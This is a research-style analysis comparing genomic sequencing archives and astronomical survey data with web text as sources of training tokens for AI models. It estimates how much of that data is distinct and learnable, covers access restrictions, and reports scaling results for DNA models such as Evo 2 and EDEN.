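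The largest research collections are also well short of the goals set in 2015, when groups in the United States and China each hoped to sequence a million genomes within a few years. UK Biobank, which follows the health of half a million British volunteers, has sequenced about 490,000 complete genomes. All of Us, an American government program with a goal of a million participants, had released a little over 400,000 by early 2025. At 90 billion bases per person, UK Biobank's reads still come to about 44 petabases, two thirds of everything public in the European archive. Companies hold large collections too. A contributor to vincenthus's forum thread says the drug company Regeneron has a million exomes, which cover only the 1 to 2% of the genome that codes for proteins.

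Price explains much of the shortfall. Sequencing a human genome cost about $1,000 in 2015, and the forecasters said the price had to fall at least another ten- to a hundredfold before hundreds of millions of people could be sequenced. Illumina's *Access to Genomics* gives a price of $200 on the company's newest machines, the NovaSeq X series, which is only a fivefold drop since 2015. That figure comes from the manufacturer, and the best-known independent price series ends in 2022. The US National Human Genome Research Institute compiles that series, and Our World in Data republishes it in *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023). At $200 each, 100 million genomes would cost $20 billion and 2 billion would cost $400 billion. By comparison, Illumina expects revenue of about $4.6 billion in 2026.

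### How much DNA do the machines read in a year?

Nobody publishes a worldwide total for DNA sequencing, but the available figures allow a rough range. vincenthus divided Illumina's annual product revenue of $4.1 billion by the lowest price per gigabase on its main machine at the time, $4.84, and got 0.85 exabases for 2023. This is probably too high, because it assumes that every customer paid the lowest price and counts money spent on machines as if it had been spent on sequencing.

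Illumina's running total gives a lower estimate. If output grows by 30% a year, the total to date is about 4.3 times the latest year's output, so a total of one exabase in 2023 would imply 0.23 exabases for that year. The company said "more than" one exabase, so the true figure could be higher.

Recent growth is close to that rate. Illumina's *ILMN Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reported that output on its connected high- and mid-throughput machines had again grown by more than 30% in a year. Applying 30% to both estimates gives 0.4 to 1.4 exabases for 2025. A zettabase is 700 to 2,500 times as much. Even the forecast's slowest case, 3.6 exabases, was 2.5 to 9 times too high.

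The forecast was more accurate for capacity. Its figure of 35 petabases for 2015 was what the world's sequencers could read if they ran all the time. According to an estimate in a spreadsheet cited in the same forum thread, all the sequencers sold by 2023, running full time, could together have read 38 million human genomes a year, or about 3.4 exabases. For 2023, the forecast's formula gives 1.4 exabases with an 18-month doubling time and 9 with a 12-month one, so capacity grew at a rate between the two. Laboratories use only a fraction of this capacity. The spreadsheet's estimate includes old sequencers that have probably been retired, which makes the idle share look larger than it is.

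Illumina counted 890 NovaSeq X systems in use in 2026, up from 352 shipped by the end of 2023. Clinical customers, such as hospitals and diagnostic companies, now account for about 65% of its revenue from sequencing supplies, and it expects research customers to spend less in 2026 than in 2025. This probably explains why sequencing output is growing faster than the public archives. Funding agencies and journals usually require researchers to deposit their reads, as jefftk notes, but a laboratory testing a patient's tumor does not have to.

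The forecast for storage looks more accurate than the one for sequencing. On the same assumptions, laboratories had produced 2 to 6 exabases in total by the end of 2025. Karasikov and colleagues processed 4.8 petabases of reads that took up 2.5 petabytes compressed, or about half a byte per base including quality scores. At that rate, keeping every read ever made would take 1 to 3 exabytes, which is around the bottom of the forecast range if that range referred to total storage. Laboratories have certainly deleted some of those reads, so the amount in storage is smaller.

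### What the telescopes have delivered

The forecast for astronomy depended on the SKA, which was still under construction in 2025. The forecasters expected about 3,000 antennas to send up to 600 terabytes a second to a central computer. The telescope now being built will have 197 dishes in South Africa and 131,072 small antennas in Western Australia. In March 2025, the Australian half produced its first image with fewer than 1% of its antennas. The SKA Observatory plans to complete the telescope around the end of the decade and to archive about 700 petabytes a year. If it does, the forecast of an exabyte a year will have been roughly right about the amount but several years too early.

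The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which works with visible light, will photograph the whole southern sky every few nights for ten years with a 3,200-megapixel camera. The observatory expects to collect about 20 terabytes of data a night. With around 300 usable nights a year, that is 6 petabytes a year and 60 petabytes over the whole survey.

Unlike radio telescopes, the Rubin Observatory will store more data than it collects. It keeps its raw images and reprocesses all of them from scratch for each major data release. The observatory expects a final image collection of about 500 petabytes, eight times what its camera will have recorded. The processed copies are easier to use but add no new observations.

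Rubin released its first images in June 2025. Even if it had collected data at its full planned rate of 6 petabytes a year from then on, it would have only about 9 petabytes of raw images by December 2026. That rate is less than half of what users deposit at the European Bioinformatics Institute each year. Schatz's prediction that genomics would overtake astronomy therefore holds for now, at least against the largest optical survey, but the SKA would put astronomy far ahead.

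Space telescopes produce much less, because everything they record has to reach Earth by radio. Euclid, a European Space Agency (ESA) telescope that is mapping galaxies to study dark matter and dark energy, sends back about 100 gigabytes a day, or about 0.2 petabytes over a six-year survey. Gaia, another ESA mission, measured the positions and movements of nearly two billion stars from 2014 until January 2025. ESA planned to include about 0.5 petabytes in Gaia's fourth data release, scheduled for December 2026. Because Gaia has stopped observing, any later release can only draw on data it has already sent.

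The table compares the forecast with how much data each source holds and adds. The figures for all DNA sequencing are the rough estimates above, and those for the SKA and Rubin come from the observatories' plans.

| Source of data | 2015 forecast for 2025 | Produced or stored so far | Added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All DNA sequencing, in bases | Up to 1 zettabase a year | 2 to 6 exabases produced by the end of 2025 | 0.4 to 1.4 exabases in 2025 |
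| All DNA sequencing, in bytes | 2 to 40 exabytes | At most 1 to 3 exabytes | At most 0.2 to 0.7 exabytes |
| European Nucleotide Archive, raw reads | None | 108 petabases (January 2025) | About 20 petabases |
| European Bioinformatics Institute, all archives | None | 123 petabytes (end of 2024) | 16 petabytes |
| GenBank, finished sequence | None | 60 trillion bases (August 2026) | 10 to 16 trillion bases |
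| Square Kilometre Array | 1 exabyte a year | Early test data only | About 0.7 exabytes, once complete |
| Rubin Observatory, raw images | None | At most about 9 petabytes | 6 petabytes |
| Euclid, data sent to Earth | None | About 0.1 petabytes | 0.04 petabytes |
| Gaia, fourth release | None | 0.5 petabytes | No new observations |

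## How much of that data could a model learn from?

The 2015 forecast was that human genomes would need 2 to 40 exabytes of storage by 2025. A byte can hold four bases, so that much storage could hold 8 to 160 exabases. At one token per base, that is 20,000 to 400,000 times the effective stock of public text. If a base were worth as much as a text token, developers could keep enlarging their datasets 2.4-fold a year for another 11 to 15 years. Laboratories have sequenced only about 2 to 6 exabases, which is still 5,000 to 15,000 times the text stock.

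This comparison favors DNA, because Villalobos and colleagues excluded 60 to 90% of deduplicated web text from their estimate, while the exabases include every fragment a sequencing machine has ever read. Most of those fragments repeat others. Comparable figures for DNA and for images of the sky have to leave out the repeats.

### A million human genomes

Suppose a developer had the DNA of a million people, about twice as many as UK Biobank or All of Us has. *Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants* (Carss, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 32.5 readings per position. At 30 readings of each of the genome's 3 billion bases, a million people would yield 90,000 trillion bases, over 200 times the effective stock of text.

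Assembling the reads into one finished sequence per person removes the repeated readings and leaves 3,000 trillion bases. (Everyone inherits two copies of the genome, one from each parent, and this figure counts one. Counting both would double it.)

The million finished sequences are nearly identical. Geneticists describe a person's DNA by listing where it differs from the reference genome, a standard human sequence. A typical genome differs from it at 4.1 to 5 million sites, according to *DNA Sequence Analysis in Clinical Medicine, Proceeding Cautiously*. Some differences are longer than one base, so the number of differing bases is larger. In UK Biobank, one copy of the genome has on average 2.9 million bases in single-letter changes, 1.5 million in short insertions and deletions, and 3.6 million in longer ones. That totals 8 million bases, or 0.27% of the genome, which comes to 8 trillion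 bases for a million people.

Many people share most of these differences. Only 1 to 4% of the variants in a typical genome have a frequency below 0.5% in the population. Each of the others would appear thousands of times in a collection of a million people's genomes.

The number of distinct variants therefore grows much more slowly than the number of people. The table below counts single-letter changes and short insertions and deletions. The figures for the 1000 Genomes Project, an international survey, come from *A survey of genome-wide association studies, polygenic scores and UK Biobank*. The UK Biobank figures come from *The sequences of 150,119 genomes in the UK Biobank* and a later count by Carss and colleagues. The All of Us figures come from *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program* and the program's *All of Us Genomics & Multi-omics Quality Report* (2026).

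| Collection | People | Distinct variants | New variants per added person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 Genomes Project | 2,504 | 88 million | 35,000 |
| UK Biobank, earlier release | 150,119 | 644 million | 4,300 |
| UK Biobank, full collection | 490,640 | 1.12 billion | 1,400 |
| All of Us, earlier release | 245,388 | Over 1 billion | 4,100 |
| All of Us, June 2026 | 535,662 | Over 1.3 billion | About 1,000 |

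The last column gives the number of new variants per person added in each release. Carss and colleagues found the same pattern by drawing smaller random samples from their data. The number of common variants stopped rising as the sample grew, but the number of the very rarest variants was still rising at nearly half a million people. Sampling more varied populations would add somewhat more variants. In UK Biobank, where 93.5% of participants have European ancestry, those with African ancestry had the most variants per person.

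At about 1,000 new variants per person, a million people would have a little under 2 billion variants. Recording one takes about 34 bits, with 32 for its position among 3 billion and up to 2 for the new letter. Sequencing one more person produces about 25 gigabytes of reads but adds roughly 4 kilobytes to the list of known human variants, equivalent to two pages of plain text.

The list leaves out which variants occur together in the same person, but that information takes little space. In *Efficient DNA sequence compression with neural networks*, Silva, Pratas and Pinho (2020) note that a program with access to a reference genome can shrink a whole human genome from about 3 gigabytes to 4 megabytes. At that size, a million people's genomes would take up 4 terabytes, compared with about 2,000 terabytes for the text on the indexed web.

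Human genomes are valuable to medicine mainly because researchers can connect them to health records. As of June, All of Us, a collection run by the US National Institutes of Health, paired its genomes with nearly 482,000 electronic health records (NIH, 2026). A model trained only to predict bases could learn that some people have a G where most have an A, but not that the G raises the risk of heart disease.

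### Microbes and other species

DNA from different species is less repetitive, although close relatives still overlap a great deal. When Silva and colleagues compressed the chimpanzee genome using the human genome as a guide, the result was about a fifth of the size it was without the guide. The orangutan is more distantly related to humans, and its genome took up nearly twice as much space as the chimpanzee's when compressed with the same guide.

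Most of the unfamiliar DNA comes from microbes. Biologists who study a spoonful of soil or a sample of seawater often sequence all the DNA in it without separating the organisms. The result is called a metagenome, and it can include DNA from thousands of species that nobody has grown in a laboratory.

Chikhi and colleagues measured how much variety the public archives hold. For their project, Logan, they assembled 44,100 trillion bases of raw reads from the Sequence Read Archive, processing each of 27 million datasets separately. Their program first joined overlapping reads into unitigs, pieces of sequence that preserve almost everything in the sample, leaving 4,590 trillion bases. It then merged pieces that differed only by small biological variations into longer pieces called contigs, leaving 900 trillion bases, a forty-ninth of the original.

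Even this contains a lot of repetition, because the program never compared one dataset with another. About 285 trillion of the remaining bases are human, equal to 95,000 copies of the human genome. Cattle account for another 21 trillion, chickens for 8.8 trillion and maize for 7 trillion. The metagenomes add up to just over 130 trillion.

To estimate how much of the metagenomic sequence is distinct, Chikhi and colleagues counted 31-mers, strings of 31 consecutive bases. A long sequence without repeats has about as many distinct 31-mers as bases, because a new one starts at nearly every position. They ignored strings that appeared only once in a dataset, which excludes most reading errors. The metagenomes contained 33.9 trillion distinct 31-mers, 95% of which were missing from GenBank's collection of assembled genomes. That collection has 8.7 trillion, so the two sources together have about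 41 trillion.

This number leaves out anything new in Logan's other datasets, such as reads from animals and plants whose genomes nobody has finished assembling. But it also overstates the variety among related microbes, because one changed base alters all 31 of the strings that include it. Suppose two strains of a bacterium differ at one base in twenty. The chance that a given string of 31 bases contains no changes is 0.95³¹, or about 20%. About 80% of the second strain would therefore count as new, even though 95% of its bases match the first.

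Counting distinct proteins gives a stricter estimate. Chikhi and colleagues found 109.4 billion protein sequences in the contigs and grouped those that matched at 90% or more of their amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. This reduced the count 36-fold, to 3 billion groups. Three bases encode each amino acid, so if the average protein has 250 amino acids, one protein from each group would give 2.3 trillion bases in total. The groups contain far more protein variety than earlier databases did, but 2.3 trillion bases is a small amount of data by the standards of language models.

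The stricter count probably excludes too much, because near-duplicates help a biological model learn which changes evolution tolerates. If a thousand related bacteria have the same letter at one position and any of the four at the next, the first position probably matters to the organism and the second doesn't. A developer would therefore want many versions of a gene, but not thousands of copies of the same version. A reasonable range for the distinct sequence in public archives is 2 to 40 trillion bases, at most half the 100 trillion tokens of good public text.

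The largest DNA models have already used a large part of this data. *Pruning DNA Sequence* (Satter, Islam and Islam, 2026) reports that the model Evo 2 was trained on 9.3 trillion bases.

### From bases to tokens

The number of tokens in a genome depends on how the developer divides it. Some models treat each base as a token. Others group six bases into one, which gives 4⁶, or 4,096, possible tokens. With groups of six, 40 trillion bases become fewer than 7 trillion tokens. Grouping saves compute, but the model gets fewer opportunities to learn from the same DNA.

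The bit is a unit that doesn't depend on this choice. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. A model's loss is in bits if it is calculated with base-2 logarithms instead of natural ones. It is then also the average number of bits per symbol that a compression program would need if it used the model's predictions. DNA has four letters, so a model that knows nothing about DNA and treats them as equally likely has a loss of 2 bits per base, and any pattern it finds lowers that loss.

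Compression doesn't reduce human DNA far below 2 bits per base. GeCo3, a program by Silva and colleagues that combines many specialized predictors with a small neural network, compressed a human genome to 561 megabytes, or about 1.5 bits per base. Adding the network made the file only 3% smaller than the previous version's. Much of the rest of the saving comes from repetition within the genome. Specialized programs look for earlier copies of a sequence, including copies that run backwards on the opposite strand.

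English is much more predictable. Text made up of 26 letters and a space would take 4.75 bits per character to encode if all characters were equally likely. In a test cited in *Llamazip* (2025), a compression program based on a language model used 0.84 bits per character on a document that was probably not in the model's training data. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) measured a language model's loss on one collection of texts at 3.7 bits (2.56 nats) per token. At 4.57 characters per token, the ratio for Llama 3, that is 0.81 bits per character.

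These comparisons use different programs, and the language models are far larger than GeCo3. In *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics*, Rochkoulets, Vrček and Šikić (2026) instead trained identical models on the two kinds of data. Each model had 90 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and was trained on about 5 billion tokens from either Wikipedia or plant genomes. All learned to fill in hidden tokens using the context on both sides. A random guess among 4,096 tokens has 12 bits of uncertainty. The text models' predictions had less than 2 bits, while predictions for DNA in groups of six bases had more than 11.

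| Data and predictor | Random guess | Remaining uncertainty | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English characters, language model | 4.75 bits | 0.84 bits | 82% |
| Wikipedia tokens, small model | 12 bits | Under 2 bits | Over 83% |
| Human DNA bases, GeCo3 | 2 bits | About 1.5 bits | About 25% |
| Plant DNA in groups of six, small model | 12 bits | Over 11 bits | Under 8% |
| Chimpanzee DNA bases, GeCo3 with the human genome | 2 bits | 0.28 bits | 86% |

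Rochkoulets and colleagues also trained DNA models with byte pair encoding, the usual method for tokenizing text. Those models predicted about 3 bits better than random guessing. A model could achieve part of that gain without understanding context, because some merged tokens are more common than others.

Rochkoulets and colleagues trained five models on text and five on DNA, with the models in each group identical except for their random starting values. The text models largely agreed about which tokens were likely, while the DNA models disagreed when the comparison focused on their top choices. The DNA models also seemed to make little use of the relationships between tokens. The researchers conclude that predicting hidden DNA may not be enough to produce a broadly capable model. That is a big conclusion to draw from models with 90 million parameters, since Evo 2 has over 400 times as many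 and may find patterns they missed. But in this experiment, the same training effort extracted much less structure from DNA than from text.

### Hard to predict and worth learning

A sequence that is hard to compress contains a lot of information in the technical sense, because nothing shorter can replace it, but a model may still learn nothing from it. For example, a file of random letters can't be compressed, and training on it doesn't make a model better at anything.

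*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate measures for the part of a dataset that a model with limited compute can't predict, called entropy, and the part it can learn, called epiplexity. Epiplexity is the amount of information in the model that gives the shortest total description of the data within a compute limit, counting both the model and the errors it leaves. Photographs of animals have high epiplexity because their parts depend on one another in complex ways. Shuffling the pixels produces data with high entropy but nothing left to learn.

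The area between a model's training loss curve and its final loss is a rough estimate of epiplexity. If a DNA model's loss starts at 2 bits per base and ends at 1.5, each base can add at most 0.5 bits to that area. For a text model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the loss starts near 17 bits per token and ends near 4, so each token can add at most about 13 bits. Most of that drop happens early in training, so the actual gap between text and DNA is smaller than these maximums suggest. A DNA model could also build up a large area by improving slowly over trillions of bases.

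Some of the unpredictability in DNA is random noise that a model can't learn from. Where a stretch of the genome does nothing important, mutations can accumulate without harming the organism, and no model can predict which ones occurred. But important DNA can also be hard to predict. *mRNABench*, a set of tests for models of genetic sequences, applied a simple compression method to several types of human and other genomic regions. Sequences that encode proteins were among the hardest to compress, although their function is the best understood. How well DNA compresses is therefore a poor guide to which bases a developer should keep.

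Satter and colleagues used the model itself to choose which training data to keep. After each pass, they removed the sequences that the model already predicted well and continued with the rest. This cut processing by up to 96%, with little loss of performance on biological tasks. With more moderate cuts, the models sometimes did slightly better than with all the data. Removing the same amount at random worked less well. So did removing the sequences that the model got completely wrong, which suggests that at least some of the hardest sequences were worth keeping.

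The experiment shows that further passes over the same DNA quickly stop being useful, not that 96% of DNA is redundant. The savings are relative to very long training schedules, of 47 passes over the data in one setting and 28 in another. Every run began with a full pass, which is 2 to 4% of the full schedule, so a run that skipped 96% of the processing still saw every sequence at least once. The largest dataset had only 32.5 billion bases, and Satter and colleagues did not test how much of a much larger collection a model needs to see at all.

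### Photographs of the sky

The number of tokens in an image depends on the size of the patches. For the Rubin Observatory's 3.2-billion-pixel camera, patches of 16 by 16 pixels give

3,200,000,000 / 256 = 12.5 million tokens per exposure

Patches of 8 by 8 pixels would give four times as many tokens from the same picture, with no additional information about the sky.

The camera takes a picture about every 40 seconds, or around 900 in a ten-hour night. With 300 usable nights a year, a ten-year survey would produce about 2.7 million exposures and 34 trillion tokens. The survey's planned data volume of 60 petabytes suggests a higher limit of 117 trillion patches at two bytes per pixel, although some of that volume is presumably test and calibration data. Either way, the raw total for the whole decade is well below the effective stock of text.

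Most of those exposures repeat the same parts of the sky. If the telescope returns to each part of the southern sky every three or four nights, it will photograph each one 750 to 1,000 times over 3,000 nights. Dividing 34 trillion by those numbers leaves 34 to 45 billion distinct patches of sky. A galaxy looks different through each of the observatory's six color filters, so a generous count would multiply this by six. That gives at most about 0.3 trillion tokens, a fiftieth of what Llama 3 trained on.

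Astronomers photograph the same sky repeatedly to detect changes, such as exploding stars and moving asteroids, and to reveal faint objects by averaging the pictures. Averaging 900 exposures reduces random noise 30-fold. But the changes affect a small share of the pixels, and a model gains little from 900 noisy pictures of a galaxy if it can train on their average.

A single exposure also contains a lot of empty sky, which is never completely dark. Suppose this background delivers an average of 1,000 photons to each pixel. Photons arrive at random, so the count in a given pixel typically varies by the square root of 1,000, or about 32. Recording that variation takes about 7 bits per pixel, or 1,800 bits for a patch of 256 pixels. An English token carries 3.7 bits, so by Shannon's measure the patch holds nearly 500 times as much information as a token of text. But a model can learn only the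 average brightness and the size of the variation from the patch, so it has high entropy and almost no epiplexity.

Developers can remove much of the noise by having a program compress each patch before the main model sees it, but this doesn't add variety. Finzi and colleagues argue that differences in epiplexity help explain why training on text transfers more broadly than training on ordinary images. High epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a model learns from one source will help with another, however, and pictures of the sky are much less varied than pictures from the web.

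The Square Kilometre Array would supply far more raw data. At four bytes per pixel, its planned annual archive of 700 petabytes would make about 680 trillion patches, more than the effective stock of text. But radio images are also mostly noise, and neighboring pixels are often similar because the telescope can't resolve details smaller than several pixels. The archive will include several processed versions of the same observations as well. Until the telescope is working, any estimate of the archive's distinct, learnable content would be a guess.

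### Who may use the data

Much public DNA data is free for anyone to use. Chikhi and colleagues host all of Logan's assemblies online, and the contigs take up 310 terabytes. A developer could download them for much less than it costs to train a frontier model.

Human genomes come with far more restrictions, because DNA can identify a person and reveal disease risks that relatives share. All of Us gives registered researchers free access, and half of applicants get it within 29 hours of registering. But researchers must analyze individual records on the program's own cloud platform and, according to *A compact encoding of the genome suitable for machine learning prediction*, can download only summary data. This rule prevents a company from copying the genomes to its own data center, which it would need to do to train a frontier model.

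A trained model probably wouldn't count as summary data. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) shows that DNA models can reproduce sequences from their training data, so releasing a model trained on private genomes could also release parts of those genomes. People who join All of Us sign one consent form for the program and another for their DNA, and they can withdraw at any time. The program then deletes their information from the dataset, but nobody can simply delete it from a model that has already learned from it. Participants also agreed to medical research, and training a general chatbot is a different purpose.

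Hospitals and diagnostic companies hold most other human sequence data, which patients provided for their own care. A developer could leave all of it out and lose very little variety, because human genomes largely repeat one another. That repetition makes them a poor source of new tokens, and it also makes these privacy rules a minor obstacle to scaling. The rules matter much more for medical models, which need data linking DNA to health.

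Some researchers want biosecurity limits on access to the genomes of dangerous viruses, because a model trained on them might help someone design a worse virus. Evo 2's developers excluded from its training data the viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. This removes very few tokens. Silva and colleagues compressed a large compilation of viral genomes to 61 megabytes, about a ninth of the space needed for one human genome.

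Telescope images raise few privacy or safety problems, but observatories often give some astronomers early access. For two years, the Rubin Observatory reserves its full data releases for scientists in the United States and Chile and at partner institutions. A developer could wait or form a partnership, so the restriction delays access without reducing the total amount of data available.

### Usable tokens

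The table below lists these estimates, counting one token per base of DNA and one per patch of sky. It doesn't count repeated training on any source, so the comparable figure for text is the 100 trillion tokens of distinct, good-quality web text.

| Source | Raw volume (trillion tokens) | Distinct material (trillion tokens) | Main uncertainty | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | 510 | About 100 | Size of the web, share of good text | Mostly open, with growing restrictions |
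| One million human genomes | 90,000 | 0.005 to 8 | Whether shared variants count once or once per person | Restricted |
| Public DNA archives | 44,100 | 2 to 40 | How different a sequence must be to count as new | Mostly open |
| All DNA sequenced so far | 2 to 6 million | Probably little more than the public archives | What private laboratories hold | Mostly private |
| Rubin Observatory, ten years | 34 to 117 | 0.03 to 0.3 | Value of color and of changes over time | Open after a delay |
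| Square Kilometre Array, per year once complete | About 680 | Unknown | How much is noise or reprocessed data | Not yet available |

For human genomes, the low estimate counts one reference genome plus about 2 billion distinct variants, and the high estimate counts all 8 million differing bases in each person. For the public archives, the low estimate counts non-redundant proteins and the high estimate counts distinct 31-mers. This 20-fold uncertainty is small compared with the thousandfold drop from the raw reads to even the high estimate.

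Counting DNA in groups of six bases would divide the genomic figures by six. New samples of soil, water and gut microbes will raise those figures, while new human genomes are less likely to. But the public archives are growing slowly, and only part of what scientists deposit is new.

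## What happens when models are scaled up on DNA?

The public archives hold an estimated 2 to 40 trillion bases of distinct DNA. Researchers have trained two models on more than 9 trillion bases each, one on public data and one on a company's private collection. Results from these and many smaller models show that larger models predict DNA better but often do little better on the tasks biologists care about.

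### Predicting the next base

Genomic language models learn in much the same way as text models. Some predict each base from the ones before it, and others fill in hidden bases using the context on both sides. A model that gives all four bases equal probability has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have one of 1.

DNA has no spaces or punctuation to guide the choice of tokens. In *GENERator*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models that differed only in how they split DNA into tokens, and had each one continue stretches of DNA. Random guessing gets 25% of the bases right. Given the same number of input tokens, a model with single-base tokens got 38.1% right and one with six-base tokens got 43.2%, partly because its input covered six times as much DNA. Byte pair encoding scored under 30%. Many of its tokens are the beginnings of other tokens, so a model that predicts GCC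 when the correct token is GCCT gets no credit, even though all three letters are right.

A model's context length, the amount of DNA it can process at once, matters because a stretch of DNA can control a gene thousands of bases away. In an ordinary transformer, the standard design for text models, the computation needed to compare every token with every other grows with the square of the length. Many DNA models therefore replace most of those comparisons with operations that need less computation. According to the review *Transformer models in genomics*, this allowed HyenaDNA, an early example, to process a million bases at once. But a model doesn't necessarily use all the DNA it is given. When Wu and colleagues gave one such model six times as much DNA to work from, its accuracy rose only from 37.8% to 38.2%.

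To judge whether a mutation is harmful, researchers compare the probability that a model gives to the DNA with and without it:

score = ln P(mutated sequence) − ln P(original sequence)

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.90 at some position and G a probability of 0.01. Changing the A to a G contributes ln(0.01/0.90), or −4.5, to the score. If the probabilities were 0.30 and 0.25, the change would contribute only −0.2. (The full score also includes the effect on the letters that follow.)

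The score can indicate harm because organisms with damaging mutations leave fewer descendants, so those mutations are rare in the genomes that biologists sequence. The model can learn this pattern without data on diagnoses. However, some mutations are rare because they seldom arise. *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star* (Ye, Benegas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by comparing each score with the typical score for the same kind of mutation at sites where natural selection has little effect.

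### How Evo 2's developers chose their data

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization in California, announced Evo 2 in February 2025 with partners including Stanford and NVIDIA. They released the model, its code and its training data, called OpenGenome2. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, put the dataset at 8.84 trillion bases. These are its main parts:

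| Source | Billions of bases |
|---|---|
| Genomes of animals, plants, fungi and other eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | 6,980 |
| Metagenomes | 854 |
| Extra copies of the regions in and around eukaryotic genes | 602 |
| Genomes of bacteria and archaea | 357 |
| Mitochondria, chloroplasts and similar structures | 3 |

For the first row, the team downloaded 16,704 genomes with 10.7 trillion bases. They kept one genome from each group of genomes that were about 99% identical, then removed short fragments and the highly repetitive centers of chromosomes. This left 15,032 genomes and two thirds of the bases. The only human genome among them is the reference genome. From the metagenomes, they kept a fragment only if it contained at least one likely gene and at least 90% of its proteins belonged to families not yet in the collection.

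With the remaining DNA, the team concentrated early training on the regions around genes and counted errors in repetitive DNA at a tenth of their normal weight. They did this because most of a eukaryotic genome doesn't code for proteins, and a model trained on long stretches of raw genome did poorly on biological tasks.

Evo 2 performs poorly on the viruses that its developers excluded from its training data for biosecurity reasons, including all those that infect humans. Its scores do not correlate with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses, and when the team tried to make it write such proteins, the results were close to random. Brixi and colleagues warn that further training could undo this protection. The model learned almost nothing useful about these viruses from trillions of bases of other organisms' DNA, which shows how little can transfer from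 one kind of DNA to another.

### Evo 2 next to the text models of its time

The team trained one version with 7 billion parameters and another with 40 billion. The larger version first trained on a total of 8.7 trillion bases, using windows of 1,024 bases and then 8,192. It then trained on another 600 billion bases as the team extended the window in steps to a million. The table compares both versions with text models from 2024 and 2025. The compute figure for the 7-billion-parameter version is calculated using C = 6ND.

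| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 7B | 6.5 billion | 2.4 trillion | 9 × 10²² |
| Evo 2 40B | 40.3 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.25 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | Not published | Not published | About 5 × 10²⁶ |

Evo 2 is fairly close to the most powerful text models in training tokens but not in compute, although a 2025 commentary, *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*, describes it as having reached their scale. It was trained on 60% as many tokens as Llama 3.1-405B, with only a sixteenth of the compute. Grok 4, released five months after Evo 2, used about 220 times Evo 2's compute. A DNA token also holds at most 2 bits of information, so even comparing token counts overstates how similar the two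 kinds of training are.

### What Evo 2 can do

Brixi and colleagues tested Evo 2 on ClinVar, a database of human genetic variants that experts have labeled as harmful or benign. On 14,319 single-letter changes in protein-coding DNA, the two versions of Evo 2 ranked fourth and fifth, behind AlphaMissense, a specialized model from DeepMind; ESM-1b, a protein model; and GPN-MSA, a DNA model that compares related species. Evo 2 outperformed the other tested models on insertions and deletions, which AlphaMissense and GPN-MSA can't score, and on variants outside protein-coding DNA.

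In another test, the team trained a small network on Evo 2's internal representations of variants in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, and on laboratory measurements of the variants' effects. On coding variants the network hadn't seen, its AUROC was 0.94, which means that if it were shown one variant that disables the gene and one that doesn't, it would score the disabling one as riskier 94% of the time.

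Evo 2 can also generate DNA. Given the first 10,500 bases of a very small bacterial genome, it produced about 600,000 more. Nearly 70% of the predicted genes in the result resembled known protein families, compared with 18% for its predecessor, Evo 1. These checks were done by computer, and nobody showed that a cell could survive with such a genome.

### Larger models predict DNA better

In the developers' tests, Evo 2's perplexity fell as the model grew and as its context lengthened. *HybriDNA* (2025) reports a similar result for a different design, whose loss fell as it grew from 300 million to 3 billion to 7 billion parameters.

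The largest published experiment since Evo 2 is EDEN, a family of models from the biotechnology company Basecamp Research and its partners. The company collects microbial DNA from places such as hot springs and deep-sea sediment. *Designing AI-programmable therapeutics with the EDEN family of foundation models* (Munsamy, Ayres and colleagues, 2026) describes a 28-billion-parameter model trained on all 9.7 trillion bases in the company's collection, BaseData. Training it took 1.95 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than training Evo 2. In a January 2026 press release, Basecamp Research called this comparable in scale to "GPT-4 class models", but estimates of GPT-4's training compute are more than ten times as high.

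Before training the large model, the team trained models with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on 350 billion bases from BaseData, and three more on the same amount of metagenomic DNA from OpenGenome2. They fitted a power law to the results:

perplexity ∝ C^(−a)

A conference poster on the work, *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models*, gives the exponent *a* as about 0.058 for BaseData and 0.047 for OpenGenome2. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies perplexity by 10^(−0.058), or 0.87, on BaseData and by 0.90 on OpenGenome2. A perplexity of 3.5 would fall to about 3.06 on BaseData and 3.14 on OpenGenome2.

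Unlike the Chinchilla law, this law has no term E for the part of the loss that no model can remove. It can't hold indefinitely, because much of DNA is unpredictable, but the loss shows no sign of levelling off yet. The 28-billion-parameter model used about 130 times as much compute as the 7-billion-parameter one, and its loss was still close to the line fitted to the small models.

*METAGENE-1* (Liu, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model for spotting dangerous microbes in sewage. Its developers trained only one size, so it can't show the effect of model size, but it does show how narrowly a DNA model can learn. They trained it with one pass over 1.69 trillion bases of DNA and RNA from American wastewater. Before adding other genomes in a second stage, they measured its loss per token, which was 1.24 on wastewater, 5.22 on human DNA and 5.83 on random letters.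 After more than a trillion bases of wastewater, the model was only slightly better at predicting human DNA than random letters. The wastewater sample came from the training data, so memorization may account for part of the low loss there.

### Better prediction does not always mean better biology

For microbes, models with lower perplexity seem to be more useful. The poster *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models* reports that these models were better at predicting which mutations impair bacterial proteins. The small models often failed to complete a gene with its parts in the right order, but the 7-billion-parameter models did much better.

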